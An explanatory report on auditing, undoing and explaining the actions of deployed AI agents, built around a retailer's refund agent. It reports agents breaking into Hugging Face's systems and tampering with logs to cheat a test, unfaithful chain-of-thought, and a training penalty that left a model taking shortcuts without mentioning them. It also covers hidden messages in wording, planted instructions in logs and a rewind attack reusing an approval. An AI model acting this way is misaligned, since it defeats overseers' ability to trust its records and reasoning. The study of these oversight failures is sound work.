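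Reviewing a long record can take a lot of work. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The AI evaluation group METR (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files on a message board they weren't supposed to have. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) took three people a total of six days at OpenAI. According to Raj and colleagues, the investigators had to go through the record repeatedly, and each time they found evidence they had missed before.

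### Privacy

A useful audit trail collects customers' names, addresses and complaints in one place. Ojewale and colleagues recommend logging as little personal content as possible. The main log can hold fingerprints and redacted summaries, with references to a fuller record that fewer people can open. The retailer still needs the fuller record, because an employee who suspects a planted instruction has to read the customer's actual message.

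Agent Flight Recorder can encrypt the content of each entry with a separate key, so an auditor investigating three entries out of 1,000 can receive just those three keys. It can also put only the content's fingerprint in the chain, so the retailer can delete a customer's message without breaking the chain.

Destroying a key should make the content unreadable too, but the software can recreate each key from a master key for the whole group. The retailer would have to destroy or replace that master key as well. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that this satisfies EU privacy law. Fingerprints can also reveal predictable content. For example, anyone can calculate the fingerprint of every postcode in a country and see which one matches.

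The log also holds information about employees, such as who approved each email and when. Ojewale and colleagues warn against using audit trails to justify surveillance of workers. They want every access to the log to be recorded too.

### Logs as targets

Agents may interfere with records. Greenblatt (2026), who helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, reports that the agents tried to tamper with logs as part of an effort to cheat on a test. An agent should therefore not have permission to change or delete its own log, and separate software should write the entries. Jing's system keeps the log where the agent cannot write.

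An attacker who controls the computer that writes the log can add false entries, and the chain will protect them just as it protects true ones. Fingerprints stored elsewhere protect only the entries made before the break-in.

A log can also carry an attack. If a customer's message contains a planted instruction, the log will contain it too, and a model that searches the log for mistakes will read it. That model shouldn't have tools that could do harm. Naagarajan and Streif also warn that someone could use a monitor to find failed runs and quietly delete them. They recommend adding the monitor's alerts to the audit trail, so that deleting an alert leaves a trace.

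### Trails across several companies

The retailer's log contains its request to the payment company and the reply, but the payment company holds the record of what happened in between. The agent's vendor and the model's developer may hold other parts of the record. Investigators can't join these parts without something common to all of them, such as a reference number sent with the request.

Ojewale and colleagues propose "signed pointers" for this purpose. One company gives another a digitally signed reference to an entry in its own log, with a few harmless details such as the model version. The other company can later check that the entry exists and hasn't changed, without seeing the rest of the log. A pointer doesn't oblige anyone to keep the entry or disclose it, so the retailer would need to put both duties in its contracts.

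In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI, whose agents had broken in, and Hugging Face each held part of the evidence. OpenAI did not conclude that its agents' activity was probably related to the break-in until 20 July, after it had investigated further and contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials. That was a week after the end of the period that OpenAI later treated as the incident.

### What EU law requires

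Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically over their lifetime. According to Ojewale and colleagues, the logs must allow regulators to check whether a system worked as intended and met its legal obligations. The duty falls on the provider, which is usually the vendor when a deployer buys an agent. An agent that refunds kettles is probably not high-risk, but a deployer should check the current text of the Act for the list of high-risk uses and the date the duty starts to apply to them.

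Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that Article 12 doesn't require cryptographic protection against tampering. A provider could apparently comply with a log it can rewrite. Such a log may be enough to find a double refund, but it would be weak evidence in a dispute with a customer who says the refund never arrived.

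## Undoing what an agent did

An audit trail can show the retailer that its refund agent paid a customer twice, but someone still has to correct the mistake. Deployers have four main methods: letting the agent work on a copy, delaying its actions, restoring a saved state, or taking a second action that offsets the first. Each method needs preparation before the agent acts, and none can prevent or reverse every effect.

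### The case for checking afterwards

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case in *GoEx* for checking an agent's work after it acts instead of before. They argue that people often find it much easier to judge a result than a proposed action, especially when the action is code they would have to read and understand. For example, an employee asked to approve a database command has to predict what it will do, but after it runs they can open the customer's record and see that the address is wrong.

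In later experiments on approval, people who checked commands in advance missed many dangerous ones, which supports half of this argument. The experiments didn't test whether people catch more mistakes by checking afterwards.

Checking afterwards also lets the mistake happen, so Patil and colleagues pair it with undo and, for irreversible actions, "damage confinement", which means limiting the agent's access so that a mistake can do no more harm than the user is willing to risk. A user might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but keep the agent away from the bank account.

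Saving every version of a system so that it can be restored takes storage and computing power, so Patil and colleagues suggest grouping actions and saving the state once per group. One of their examples of undo is deleting a Slack message, but people may already have read it, as with the retailer's mistaken discount post.

They also warn that feedback on an agent's actions may arrive only after other work depends on those actions. This delay causes much of the difficulty in restoring a system.

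### Working on a copy

An agent that works on a copy leaves the original unchanged until someone accepts the result. If the work is bad, the deployer deletes the copy. The deployer needs a copy that closely resembles the original, a way to compare the two, and a way to transfer the accepted changes. Working on a copy suits files, code and product listings.

A refund made in a copy of the payment system doesn't pay the customer. It might reveal a wrong amount, but the retailer must still make the real payment. The copy also has to be cut off from the internet, because an email the agent sends from inside it is as irreversible as any other.

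Copies also go out of date. Suppose the agent spends three hours rewriting descriptions in a copy of the product catalogue while staff change prices in the original. If the retailer then replaces the original with the copy, it loses the staff's price changes.

### Delaying an action

Delaying an agent's action gives the deployer time to cancel it. Tallam (2026) argues in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* that software controlling an agent should have options beyond allowing or refusing an action, such as deferring it until some condition holds.

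The one-hour hold suggested earlier for refunds would work for emails too. Cancelling an email during that hour leaves no trace outside the company, even if the email would be irreversible (R4) once sent. This requires a queue that the agent can't bypass, a cancel function that works, and a person or program that checks the queue before the hour is up.

Delaying an agent's action helps only if someone reviews it before the delay ends, because a delay can't reverse an action that has already gone ahead. If an employee reviews the day's refunds at 6 p.m., a one-hour hold helps only with refunds the agent starts after 5 p.m. Holding every refund until after the review would cover them all, but some customers would wait a whole day.

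### Checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved state of a system that the deployer can restore later. It must cover everything the agent might change, and the deployer should keep it where the agent can't delete it. Restoring a checkpoint can undo a severe mistake. The coding company Replit, for example, told IT Brew that it had used checkpoints to reverse an agent's deletion of a database.

Restoring a checkpoint can also erase what other people have done since. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with text files. An agent edited a file, a second person sometimes edited it afterwards, and software then tried to undo the agent's edit in one of three ways:

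| Later edit by a colleague | Restore the whole file | Restore only if nobody has changed it since | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| In a separate paragraph | Colleague's edit erased | File left alone | Agent's edit removed, colleague's kept |
| On the same line | Colleague's edit erased | File left alone | File left alone |

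A three-way merge compares the saved original, the agent's version and the current version to separate the agent's changes from later ones. When the two sets of changes overlap, a person has to decide how to resolve them.

Restoring the whole file erased the colleague's work in all eight tests that included a later edit. Each result was the same for all four versions of the file, which differed only in their characters and line endings. The tests therefore show that the problem can occur, but not how often it would occur in an office.

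Waghmare and Sufi found similar exceptions in Git, a program that records successive versions of code, called commits. Their registry labels the action of making a commit as R1, or restorable, and the documented undo worked for an ordinary commit. But when the agent had made a commit in the middle of merging two lines of work, the undo restored the files but lost Git's record that a merge was under way. When a colleague had added a commit after the agent's, an instruction to go back one commit removed the colleague's commit from the history and kept the agent's, although the colleague's file remained on disk. Software that first checked whether the agent's commit was still the latest left both commits in place.

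Databases had the same weakness. In one test, the agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the undo deleted the table along with the row. The database then looked as it had before the agent acted, so a check that compared only those two states would have passed. The database's built-in rollback command could not undo changes to existing rows, because the tool had made each change final before returning.

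A more selective undo did better with those rows. It saved the old value of the row that the agent changed, and restored it only if nobody had changed that row since, so any later edit to the row was preserved. The undo worked even when someone had edited a different row in the meantime.

The retailer would have good reason to copy this approach. If it discovers at noon that the agent corrupted one address at 10 a.m., restoring the whole order database to its 10 a.m. state would wipe out two hours of orders, while restoring only the address would keep them.

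### Compensating actions

When a deployer can't restore the earlier state, it may be able to offset what the agent did with a compensating action, such as refunding a charge. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem worked out how to do this for long sequences of steps and called the method a saga. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts it to AI agents.

A saga divides a job into steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, each of which takes effect immediately, and gives each step a compensating action C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ. If step Tⱼ fails, the software compensates for the completed steps in reverse order:

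Cⱼ₋₁, Cⱼ₋₂, …, C₁

In Chang and Geng's example, an agent books a flight from San Francisco to Berlin, a hotel there, a train to Cologne, a hotel in Cologne and a flight home. If the Cologne hotel is full, the software cancels the train, then the Berlin hotel, then the first flight. Working backwards matters because a later step may rely on an earlier one. If an agent opens an account for a customer and places an order through it, the deployer has to cancel the order before closing the account.

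The deployer must define every compensating action in advance and save the details it needs, such as booking numbers and cancellation deadlines. Even then, the traveller may have to pay a cancellation fee. A saga's unfinished work is also visible to others, so the Berlin hotel may turn away another guest because of a booking the agent later cancels. A stricter method, two-phase commit, requires all the parties to agree before any change takes effect, but it takes more coordination and can leave them waiting for one another.

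An agent can't cancel a booking it has forgotten, so SagaLLM keeps a record of completed steps outside the language model and has separate agents check the plan. In one test, a driver, Pat, has to collect two friends from an airport, and at 1 p.m. an accident triples travel times around it. Without SagaLLM, the model DeepSeek R1 produced a new plan that had Pat setting off for the airport at about 1 p.m., although Pat had already arrived there at 12:40.

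The results are weak evidence that sagas help agents recover. Chang and Geng report that only SagaLLM handled the accident correctly, yet OpenAI's o1 model, working on its own, produced a schedule that they describe as feasible and that got everyone to the wedding in time. They present a few worked examples rather than success rates. All the tests were scheduling problems, so no agent had to cancel a real booking.

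### An undo agent for cloud systems

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, tested undo more directly, with a team of agents that repair faults in cloud systems. Two agents find and diagnose the fault and can only read. A third attempts a repair, and a fourth undoes the repair if it makes things worse. The software judges this with a severity score:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service commitments + w₃ × unhealthy machines

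The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive numbers. Before each attempt, the repair agent records the state of the system. It then runs up to 20 commands and measures the severity again. If the severity score is no higher than before, the changes stay. If it is higher, the undo agent mechanically works through a list of the changes, latest first, and restores the state recorded for each.

STRATUS is designed to reject any action it can't undo, or to replace it with one it can. For example, the agent moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues prove that the severity after each attempt can't exceed its starting level if undo is exact and only one agent changes the system at a time. They acknowledge that exact undo is hard for some application data and for effects on outside systems.

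The guarantee also doesn't cover what happens during an attempt. In one of the paper's examples, a faulty software update raises the severity from 15 to 24 and then to 30 before the undo agent brings it back to 15. The undo can't reverse the worse service customers would have had in the meantime.

On two benchmarks, STRATUS fixed faults at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents with every model tested. Chen and colleagues attribute its success on complex faults to its ability to try a repair, undo it and try another. But the 1.5-fold difference is between whole systems, so it doesn't measure the effect of undo alone. Evidence from live systems is also limited. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review, notes that every report of similar agents in production comes from the operator that built them.

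### Whether undo invites carelessness

A deployer that expects to undo mistakes may test its agent less and check its work less often, and this effect can be quantified. Even the best undo also can't take back information that the agent has disclosed.

With the figures used earlier for the refund agent, an average error costs the retailer $600 without recovery and $182.40 with it. The agent's error rate would have to rise from 0.5% to more than 1.6% before errors cost as much as they did without recovery. If the error rate stayed the same but staff became less attentive, the agent would stop being worth using when the share of errors noticed in time fell from the assumed 90% to below about 43%. Carelessness would have to be severe to cancel the benefit of undo, but it could develop gradually, so the retailer needs to keep measuring both the error rate and the share of errors noticed in time.

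Undo doesn't have to cover every action, which answers the second objection. If an action can't be undone, Patil and colleagues would restrict the agent's access to it, and STRATUS would refuse it. A retailer that lets its agent pay refunds on its own, as suggested earlier, also gives its employees more time to check emails before they go out.

### When a confirmation is lost

Some mistakes happen because the agent lacks information about what it has already done. Suppose the refund agent requests a $40 refund for order 512. The payment system sends the money, but the connection fails before its reply arrives. The agent receives only an error, so it tries again, and the customer receives $80.

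Giving up after an error isn't safe either, because the agent can't tell whether the connection failed before or after the request arrived. If it failed before, giving up would leave the customer with nothing.

An idempotency key removes the ambiguity by giving a repeated request the same effect as a single one. The retailer's software gives each intended refund a unique reference, such as "complaint 8841, refund 1", and sends it with the request. The payment system stores the reference with the result. If a second request arrives with the same reference, the payment system returns the stored result instead of paying again.

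For this to work, the payment system has to store and check the keys. The retailer's software has to reuse the same key when it retries a refund and create a new one for each new refund. If it reused the old key for a new refund, a customer whose replacement kettle also arrives cracked might never get the second refund.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents cope with lost confirmations. Its 12 tasks, such as renewing a subscription or making a wire transfer, took place in simulated business systems. Each trial paired a normal run with one in which the change went through but the confirmation was lost. The main study had 2,880 pairs and used two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B.

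The agents completed 83.5% of the normal runs. In the cases they had completed normally, they recovered from the lost confirmation only 46.7% of the time. When the software simply retried after an error, 53.3% of trials ended with a duplicate, such as a second payment.

The researchers then ran the same tasks with two newer commercial models, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The table gives recovery rates among the runs the agents could complete without a fault.

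| Method | Small models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Retry after any error | 42.8% | 21.5% |
| Send keys, which 3 of the 12 tasks' servers support | 53.5% | 33.2% |
| Send keys, which all 12 tasks' servers support | Not tested | 97.2% |

With simple retries, newer models still produced duplicates, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 65.6% of trials and GLM-5.2 in 51.3%. Their recovery rates were lower, but 12 tasks are too few to show that newer models are worse. GLM-5.2's recovery rate with retries could plausibly be anywhere from 0% to 50%. The results also depend on the retry software, which was set to repeat a failed call up to three times.

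Keys worked fully only where the server supported them. In the main study, the agents always recovered on the three tasks with support and never caused a duplicate. Three other tasks avoided duplicates for other reasons, such as a database that rejected repeated changes. The remaining six tasks had no such protection and accounted for all the duplicates. The average advantage of keys over all 12 tasks, 10.7 points, was therefore uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0 to 24 points.

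When the researchers added support for idempotency keys to every server, duplicates disappeared and only 21 of 762 runs failed to recover. In 17 of those, the model had returned an empty or invalid response before making any tool call. A retailer should therefore ask whether its payment company supports these keys before looking for a more capable model.

If a service doesn't support keys, the agent can check what happened before it retries, for example by looking up the refunds for order 512. Sah and colleagues tested this with the newer models on four tasks that involve several changes. After a lost confirmation, agents that checked first recovered in 75% of runs, compared with 43% for those that simply retried. This test was added after the main study, so it is more exploratory.

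Failures partway through a change were much harder to recover from. On the same four tasks, retries and keys never led to recovery, while checking first worked in 26% of runs. All of these successes were in one task, where the agent could see that a new cloud service was already running and go on to the next step. In the Git task, the interrupted command had left a lock file that blocked further work, and finding such a problem is of little use if the agent has no way to fix it.

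Retrying is sensible when nothing has changed yet. When the fault came before the change, agents recovered with simple retries in 78% of runs across all 12 tasks. There were no duplicates among the runs that the agents could otherwise complete.

### Restoring an agent's memory

Many agent products let a user rewind the agent to an earlier checkpoint. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that this can make matters worse, because the checkpoint restores the agent's memory but doesn't reverse what the agent did to other companies' systems.

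In one example, a user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent generates a random reference for the payment and sends the money. It then contacts a service that confirms receipts, and a malformed reply crashes the agent. The software restores the checkpoint from before the payment. The agent now has no record of the payment, so it generates a new reference and pays again. The bank treats the second request as a separate payment because the references differ.

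In tests with a simulated bank, the agent paid twice in all 10 runs that restored a checkpoint and in none of the 10 runs without a checkpoint. If Bob controls the receipt service, he can cause the crash on purpose and repeat the double payment.

The bank in this test checked for duplicate references, but the protection failed because the agent had invented the reference and no longer had it after the restore. Ordinary software can avoid this by calculating the reference, or key, from something that a restore doesn't change, such as the complaint number. Sah and colleagues calculated such keys from the task and the details of the request. But a language model may word its request differently after a restore. If the key depended on a free-text reason for the refund, a new wording would produce a new key.

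Restoring a checkpoint can also let an agent reuse a single-use approval. Suppose a manager gives an agent approval to delete one customer's data. After the deletion, a dishonest employee rewinds the agent to the moment when it received the approval and tells it to delete another customer's data. In the experiments, the attack worked both times when the server checked only that the approval was genuine. It failed when the server kept a list of used approvals.

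Zheng and colleagues looked at 12 widely used agent frameworks and found reports of related problems in all of them, including repeated charges and emails. None of the frameworks guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once. According to Google's documentation for its framework, rewinding can't undo effects on outside systems.

Newer checkpoint systems deal with parts of the problem. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) reports that AgentRewind saves the agent's memory and its working environment together, so that the two match after a restore. But a bank's systems are still outside any environment that the deployer can save. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) describes another system, Crab, which gives a restored agent stored replies so that it doesn't repeat completed actions.

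ACRFence would keep a log outside the agent of the agent's irreversible tool calls. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new call with the log. If the call had the same purpose as an earlier one, the agent would get the earlier reply and the new call wouldn't run. If the purpose differed, the software would block the call until someone confirmed that the agent was starting a new line of work. The researchers haven't tested this design, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a call or be fooled by an attacker.

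### How rare rollback is

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveys 435 works related to agents that keep memories, permissions and other information between sessions. Of these, 269 deal with retrieving stored information, but only 27 offer any way to roll back decisions that this information had affected. None reports how often recovery succeeded after the information became corrupted, or what resources it took.

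Ding and colleagues deliberately searched for work on rollback, so their selection probably overstates how common it is in this field. They don't claim to have found every relevant work. Their survey also mainly covers agents' stored information, so the figure of 27 is weak evidence of how many payment or cloud systems offer an undo.

The lack of measured success rates matters more to a deployer than the small number of systems. The retailer assumed that it could correct 80% of the errors it noticed in time, and this literature contains no better figure. The retailer would have to rehearse recoveries to get one. Staff could introduce double refunds, wrong addresses and lost confirmations into a test copy of its systems, try to correct each one, and record how often they succeed and how long it takes. Some rehearsals should include new orders placed after the mistake, since a recovery that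 erases them would otherwise look like a success.

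## Explanations of why an agent acted

A retailer that corrects an agent's mistaken refund still has to find out why the agent paid it. Language models readily generate reasons for their actions, but those reasons may be wrong. An explanation is faithful if it names what actually caused the action. It can be clear and consistent with the returns policy without being faithful.

### Five kinds of explanation

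Suppose a customer wants $90 back for a coffee machine that arrived 45 days ago and has stopped working. The returns policy allows refunds for 30 days. The customer adds that a manager has already promised the money, which isn't true, and the agent pays. People might call any of the following an explanation of that refund:

| Kind of explanation | In this case | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
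| A plan shown beforehand | "Read the order, check the policy, refund if eligible, email the customer" | Why the eligibility check failed |
| Reasoning written during the task | "The machine is faulty and the policy covers faulty goods, so refund $90" | Whether the supposed promise influenced the agent |
| An account given afterwards | "I paid because faulty goods qualify for a refund" | Whether this was the cause or a plausible guess |
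| The rule or input that decided the case | The agent refuses the same request when it doesn't mention a manager | How the mention had this effect inside the model |
| Evidence from inside the model | Activity linked to authority rises when the model reads "manager" | Whether that activity led to the refund |

The agent followed a sound plan, but the mistake happened within one of the steps. Even an accurate plan may therefore reveal nothing about the cause of a failure.

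The reasoning an agent writes during a task before it acts, often called a chain of thought, can influence the action, unlike an explanation given afterwards. Agents have given false explanations after real incidents. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) warns that an agent's plans and its reasons for using a tool may also be plausible justifications that had no effect on the outcome.

When ordinary software applies a rule, the rule reliably explains the result. If POLAR, the system Kang and colleagues built, applies a rule to refuse a call because a flight change is hard to undo, that rule explains the refusal. In the coffee machine example, the $100 limit explains why the payment tool accepted the request, but not why the agent made it.

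### The planted-hint test

Researchers usually can't observe what caused a model's answer, so they create a cause and see whether the model reports it. The standard test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a professor's supposed opinion.
3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, count the hint as having influenced it.
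4. Check whether the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The result is a faithfulness rate:

faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all influenced answers

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to a 2023 paper by Turpin and colleagues, who biased prompts by, for example, arranging the correct answers to earlier questions in a pattern. The models followed such cues without mentioning them in their reasoning.

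Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* tested whether models trained to reason at length acknowledge hints that change their answers. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so a detailed explanation isn't necessarily a faithful one.

Young then tested 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and six types of hint. In 10,276 cases a written hint changed the answer, and the reasoning acknowledged it in 69.7% of them. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models weren't reliably more faithful, but the type of hint made a big difference:

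| What the hint claimed | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from a stolen answer key | 79.4% |

The supposed promise from a manager is most like the professor's opinion. If the pattern also holds for refunds, social pressure may be among the influences that the agent's reasoning is most likely to leave out.

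These rates depend heavily on the scoring method. The figures above come from an AI judge that looked for signs that the answer depended on the hint. Young also used a looser method that accepted any matching keyword and sent only unclear cases to AI judges. This raised the overall rate to 82.6%, and the rate for the professor hint from 53.9% to 97.3%. The models apparently mentioned the professor nearly every time, but often without indicating that they had relied on the professor's opinion.

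DeepSeek-R1's faithfulness rate was 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice the 39% in Anthropic's. Young suggests that the newer study used more explicit hints and a more lenient judge, and that the model may have changed. The difference is therefore weak evidence that models have become more faithful.

### Reasoning and final answers

Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for words related to the hint. These words appeared in the reasoning in about 87.5% of cases and in the answers in 28.6%. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B referred to the hint in its reasoning in 93% of cases, but never in its answers. These figures are rough because a keyword can appear without the model admitting that the hint influenced it.

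*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar gap among 10,506 cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. In 55.4% of them, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer, and in 11.8% it mentioned the hint in neither. A retailer that keeps only the agent's final message would lose the most useful part of the explanation.

However, an agent's reasoning may not be available. Davies and Bearman (2026) note in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that developers have reasons to withhold it. Competitors could use it to train their own models, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman recommend giving the raw text to qualified outsiders such as accredited researchers and governments, but this wouldn't directly help an ordinary retailer.

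### Trying the test on a refund agent

A retailer can run its own version of the hint test. It might take 200 old complaints that the agent correctly refused, add to each a sentence about a manager's promise, and have the agent handle them again in a copy of the retailer's systems. If the agent now pays 20 of them and its reasoning mentions the promise in 14 of those, its faithfulness rate is 70%.

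The 20 payments matter more than the 70% faithfulness rate. They show that one false sentence overturns a tenth of the agent's correct refusals, and the retailer should fix that whether or not the agent's reasoning mentions the sentence. The faithfulness rate mainly indicates how much a reviewer could learn from reading the reasoning. In six of the 20 cases, the reasoning would contain no sign of what went wrong.

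Some answers also change by chance. Young ran each question once with the hint and once without, using settings meant to minimise randomness. The retailer would do better to run each complaint several times with the added sentence and several times without it.

### Other ways reasoning can mislead

The hint test mainly detects reasoning that justifies an answer the model had already settled on. Davies and Bearman describe two other problems. A model may need the text it writes to reach its answer, even though the words don't reflect the calculation it performs. It may also hide information in its choice or order of words.

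Researchers can also test for these problems by altering the reasoning and checking whether the model's performance falls as expected. Another test is to reword the reasoning while keeping its apparent meaning. If performance then drops, the model was relying on something in the exact wording that a reader couldn't see.

No leading developer publishes results from a full set of such tests. The 2026 disclosures that Davies and Bearman collected also vary in what they found. OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model, released in September, showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models, so its reasoning was less useful for spotting misbehaviour. The model could also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its predecessors, though its reasoning was still readable and informative. Anthropic's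 tests kept finding unfaithful reasoning, but less of it in more powerful models.

The companies use different tests, so readers can't use these results to rank their models. But the results give a deployer a reason to repeat its own hint test when a vendor changes the underlying model.

### Google's accidental penalty

Training can also teach a model to stop mentioning what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended.

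Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that language about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and didn't mention 11 of them. If the 26% rise meant 126 shortcuts at the end, about 46 of those went unmentioned. Unmentioned shortcuts would then have roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to about 80. The 61% figure measures language rather than shortcuts, so it overstates the fall in shortcuts that a reader could have found.

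In a similar run without this penalty on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. But it was a small run and not part of any released model, so the size of the effect may differ in other models.

Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A deployer that adjusts its own agent could make the same mistake. If the retailer rewarded the agent for reasoning that cites the returns policy, the agent might cite the policy more often without making better decisions.

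### Whether actions follow the reasoning

An agent's reasoning can leave out an influence and still drive what the agent does. Researchers can test whether reasoning drives actions by giving an agent reasoning from elsewhere and observing what it does. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), agents moving around simple grid worlds followed reasoning that the researchers had inserted from a different decision. Editing the model's internal activity while it reasoned gave the researchers only limited control over the action.

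*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) reports similar results for two small models that had to avoid moving locked files. In one version, a log contained a file's status followed by a notice that the status had switched. Without written reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved 17 files that were now locked and 4 that were now unlocked, apparently relying on the outdated status. When it wrote its own reasoning, it moved 4 locked files and 37 unlocked ones. Its action also tended to follow whatever reasoning the researchers supplied.

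*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) examines separately whether an agent's decision follows from its reasoning and whether its action follows from its decision. Agents almost always carried out their stated decisions, but those decisions often didn't follow from the reasons given. When agents had to state their conclusions explicitly, the mismatch between decision and action was 0.7% for Claude Haiku and 1.4% for DeepSeek. When researchers had to extract the conclusions from free text, it was 22–26%. Much of the apparent mismatch therefore came from how it was measured.

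These findings are compatible with the results of the hint tests. The false promise may have led the agent to write that faulty goods qualify for a refund, and that sentence may then have led it to pay. The written reasoning would be a real cause of the refund but would omit the false promise that led to the mistake.

If the retailer requires the agent to end its reasoning with a fixed entry such as "decision: refuse", software can compare the entry with the tool call and hold any payment that contradicts it. This would catch an agent that decides to refuse and then pays, but not one that decides to pay for a bad reason.

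### Whether explanations help people judge

Experiments on AI advice, most of them from before agents became common, suggest that even a faithful explanation may not help an employee tell good refunds from bad ones. Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong, and people were no more accurate with explanations than when they saw only how confident the AI was in its recommendation.

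Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested ways to make people think before accepting an AI's advice, such as having them decide before they saw its suggestion. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than with simple explanations. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so staff might look for ways around them.

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that people solving mazes with an AI's help relied less on its wrong advice when the mazes were hard and an explanation made the advice much easier to check. This suggests that people accept bad advice partly because checking it doesn't seem worth the effort.

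Suppose an agent approves a refund by mistake. If its explanation is "Delivered 2 October, refund requested 16 November, limit 30 days", an employee can see in seconds that the request came too late. She would have to look up the policy to find the same mistake if the agent wrote only "The policy covers faulty goods".

### Supervising agents through plans and traces

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, but people can still infer more from a plan than it supports. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), experienced developers treat a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do. Other users take fluent writing or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy.

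*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) describes an experiment in which people shared everyday tasks with an agent in a simulated environment. The conditions ranged from full automation to full user control of planning and execution. Taking part in the planning didn't lead people to trust the agent appropriately, and the researchers warn that a plausible plan can mislead users about both the plan and its execution.

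After an agent finishes a task, people can check its trace, the record of its steps that a product shows to users. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people do this with Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, most or all of them employees of a large technology company.

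In the first study, participants supervised several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket, so it used an estimate. Only three of those participants noticed, and none of the three reached the right answer.

The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a cited answer that linked each claim to a screenshot, and a specification that listed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed.

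| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Cited answer | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. The flowchart seems to have encouraged this, because it showed a sensible series of steps but didn't show that the agent had done one of them badly.

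The comparison is only suggestive because the percentages for wrong answers appear to represent 9, 12 and 15 judgements out of 23, and the tasks differed between formats. The researchers also made the summaries by hand.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the specification into a new interface. Participants found errors about 0.65 standard deviations faster than with the original interface, but their overall accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were about 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right. The study had only 12 participants, so these effect sizes are uncertain. Even so, a retailer should worry about an interface that makes its reviewers faster and more confident without making them more accurate.

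Giving people more facts worked better in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, where adding the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps to approval prompts reduced unsafe approvals. The two studies used different tasks, so the reason for the difference can't be isolated. People may make better use of facts they can compare with a clear instruction than of a story about how the agent worked.

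For the $90 refund, a specification would list "delivered within the last 30 days" as a requirement and "a manager promised this refund" as an assumption. Software should check the delivery requirement against the order record and fill in the result. If the agent fills it in instead, it might mark the requirement as met when it isn't, and the employee would then see a checklist that wrongly supports the refund.

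### Finding the input that decided a case

A more direct way to explain an action is to change one thing and run the case again. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this. Their software samples a model's responses to many prompts and picks out unexpected behaviour. An AI investigator then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, and a second AI judges how well the results support the investigator's explanation.

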